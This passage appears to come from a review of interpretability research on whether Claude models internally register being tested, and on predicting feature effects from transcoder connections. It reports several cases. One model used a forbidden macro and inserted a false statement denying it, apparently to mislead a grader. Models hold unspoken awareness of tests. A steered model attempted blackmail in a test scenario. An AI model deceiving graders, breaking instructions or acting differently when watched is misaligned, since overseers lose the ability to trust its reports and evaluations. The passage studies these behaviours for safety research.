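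The researchers used seven tests of alignment and nine of capability. For each response, they took NLA descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens, and a language model judged whether any of them referred to a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses on ten of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the tested model's written responses never mentioned being tested. Written mentions exceeded 5% of responses on only one test, in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer.

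The percentages depend heavily on the rule that a response counts as aware if the judge flags even one of its 50 descriptions. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, about 39% of responses would count as aware. In real use, only two of 50 coding sessions from within Anthropic counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. A false-alarm rate that low can't explain the higher percentages on the tests, but an NLA figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

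The blackmail test served as an unplanned positive control, and the NLA found less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in writing. The researchers attribute this mainly to sampling, since the relevant remark occupies only a small part of a long response. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark also did not mention a test. A low NLA reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware.

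The NLA readings also shifted as expected when the researchers changed the activations or made the prompts more realistic, though several of the differences for realistic prompts were small enough to be noise. The most informative result was that subtracting directions associated with testing steadily reduced awareness on three alignment tests, both in the NLA readings and in the model's own writing, which doesn't pass through the NLA.

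All these results could still reflect how test-like the text is, rather than a belief by the model that it is being tested. Even the directions came from comparing two similar prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, some NLA descriptions named the benchmark, but a model can recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that it is being tested. The evidence from SAEs doesn't resolve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that active latents generally supported the NLA's claims, but they measured this across all kinds of claims. Latents are also often too broad to confirm a specific claim, and both tools use the same activations.

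Several methods therefore support the claim that Opus 4.6 represents signs of a test and that these representations can affect what it writes. On the seven tests where it wrote nothing about being tested, the evidence for an unstated suspicion comes mainly from the NLA. To find out whether such a suspicion improves the model's behaviour, a researcher would have to measure the behaviour as well as the awareness.

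Two other cases show how much a second method adds. Claude Mythos Preview, told not to use macros (reusable pieces of code), used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. The program proves the line was false, but the explanation that the model meant to mislead a grader comes from NLA descriptions. In the other case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool had returned 492. NLA descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then traced the influence of SAE latents on the output and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the tool ran. This supports the NLA's account of where the answer came from, but not its descriptions of the model as deceptive.

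### Do a feature's connections predict its effects?

The evidence for curve detectors includes the weights into and out of them, while the evidence for evaluation awareness consists of activations and behaviour. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether connections can also help identify features in a language model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but has latents that pass information to later layers.

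When asked for the colour of grass, the model activated two latents that both seemed to mean "green". They responded to similar texts and directly raised the probability of similar words. But suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it. The researchers ranked the later latents connected to each one by connection strength and how often the pair was active together. The latent that had no effect on the answer was connected to latents related to colour codes used in programming, while the effective one was connected to latents for naming colours.

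This difference led the researchers to predict that the first latent would matter when the question is about a colour code. When they asked for the code for green and suppressed that latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Because the connections had suggested both the prompt and the latent before the test, this is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards.

They then made ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to have the effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

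| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the latent most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, guessing puts the right latent at an average position of 2.5. The standard descriptions scored 0.457, which corresponds to an average position of 2.4, so they were almost useless for this task. Using connections helped only modestly, with a score of 0.355 and an average position of 2.1. The test covered only ten groups, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

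The evidence from connections and from interventions is only partly independent, because both use latents from the same dictionary. A latent that mixes two features could therefore have mixed connections and effects. The ranking of connections depends on which latents were active together in a sample of text, as well as on the weights.

The researchers also tried the method on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, which that model usually recognises as a test. Among several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that latent made the model attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. With four candidates, for example, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, so this single success adds little to the evidence from the ten groups.
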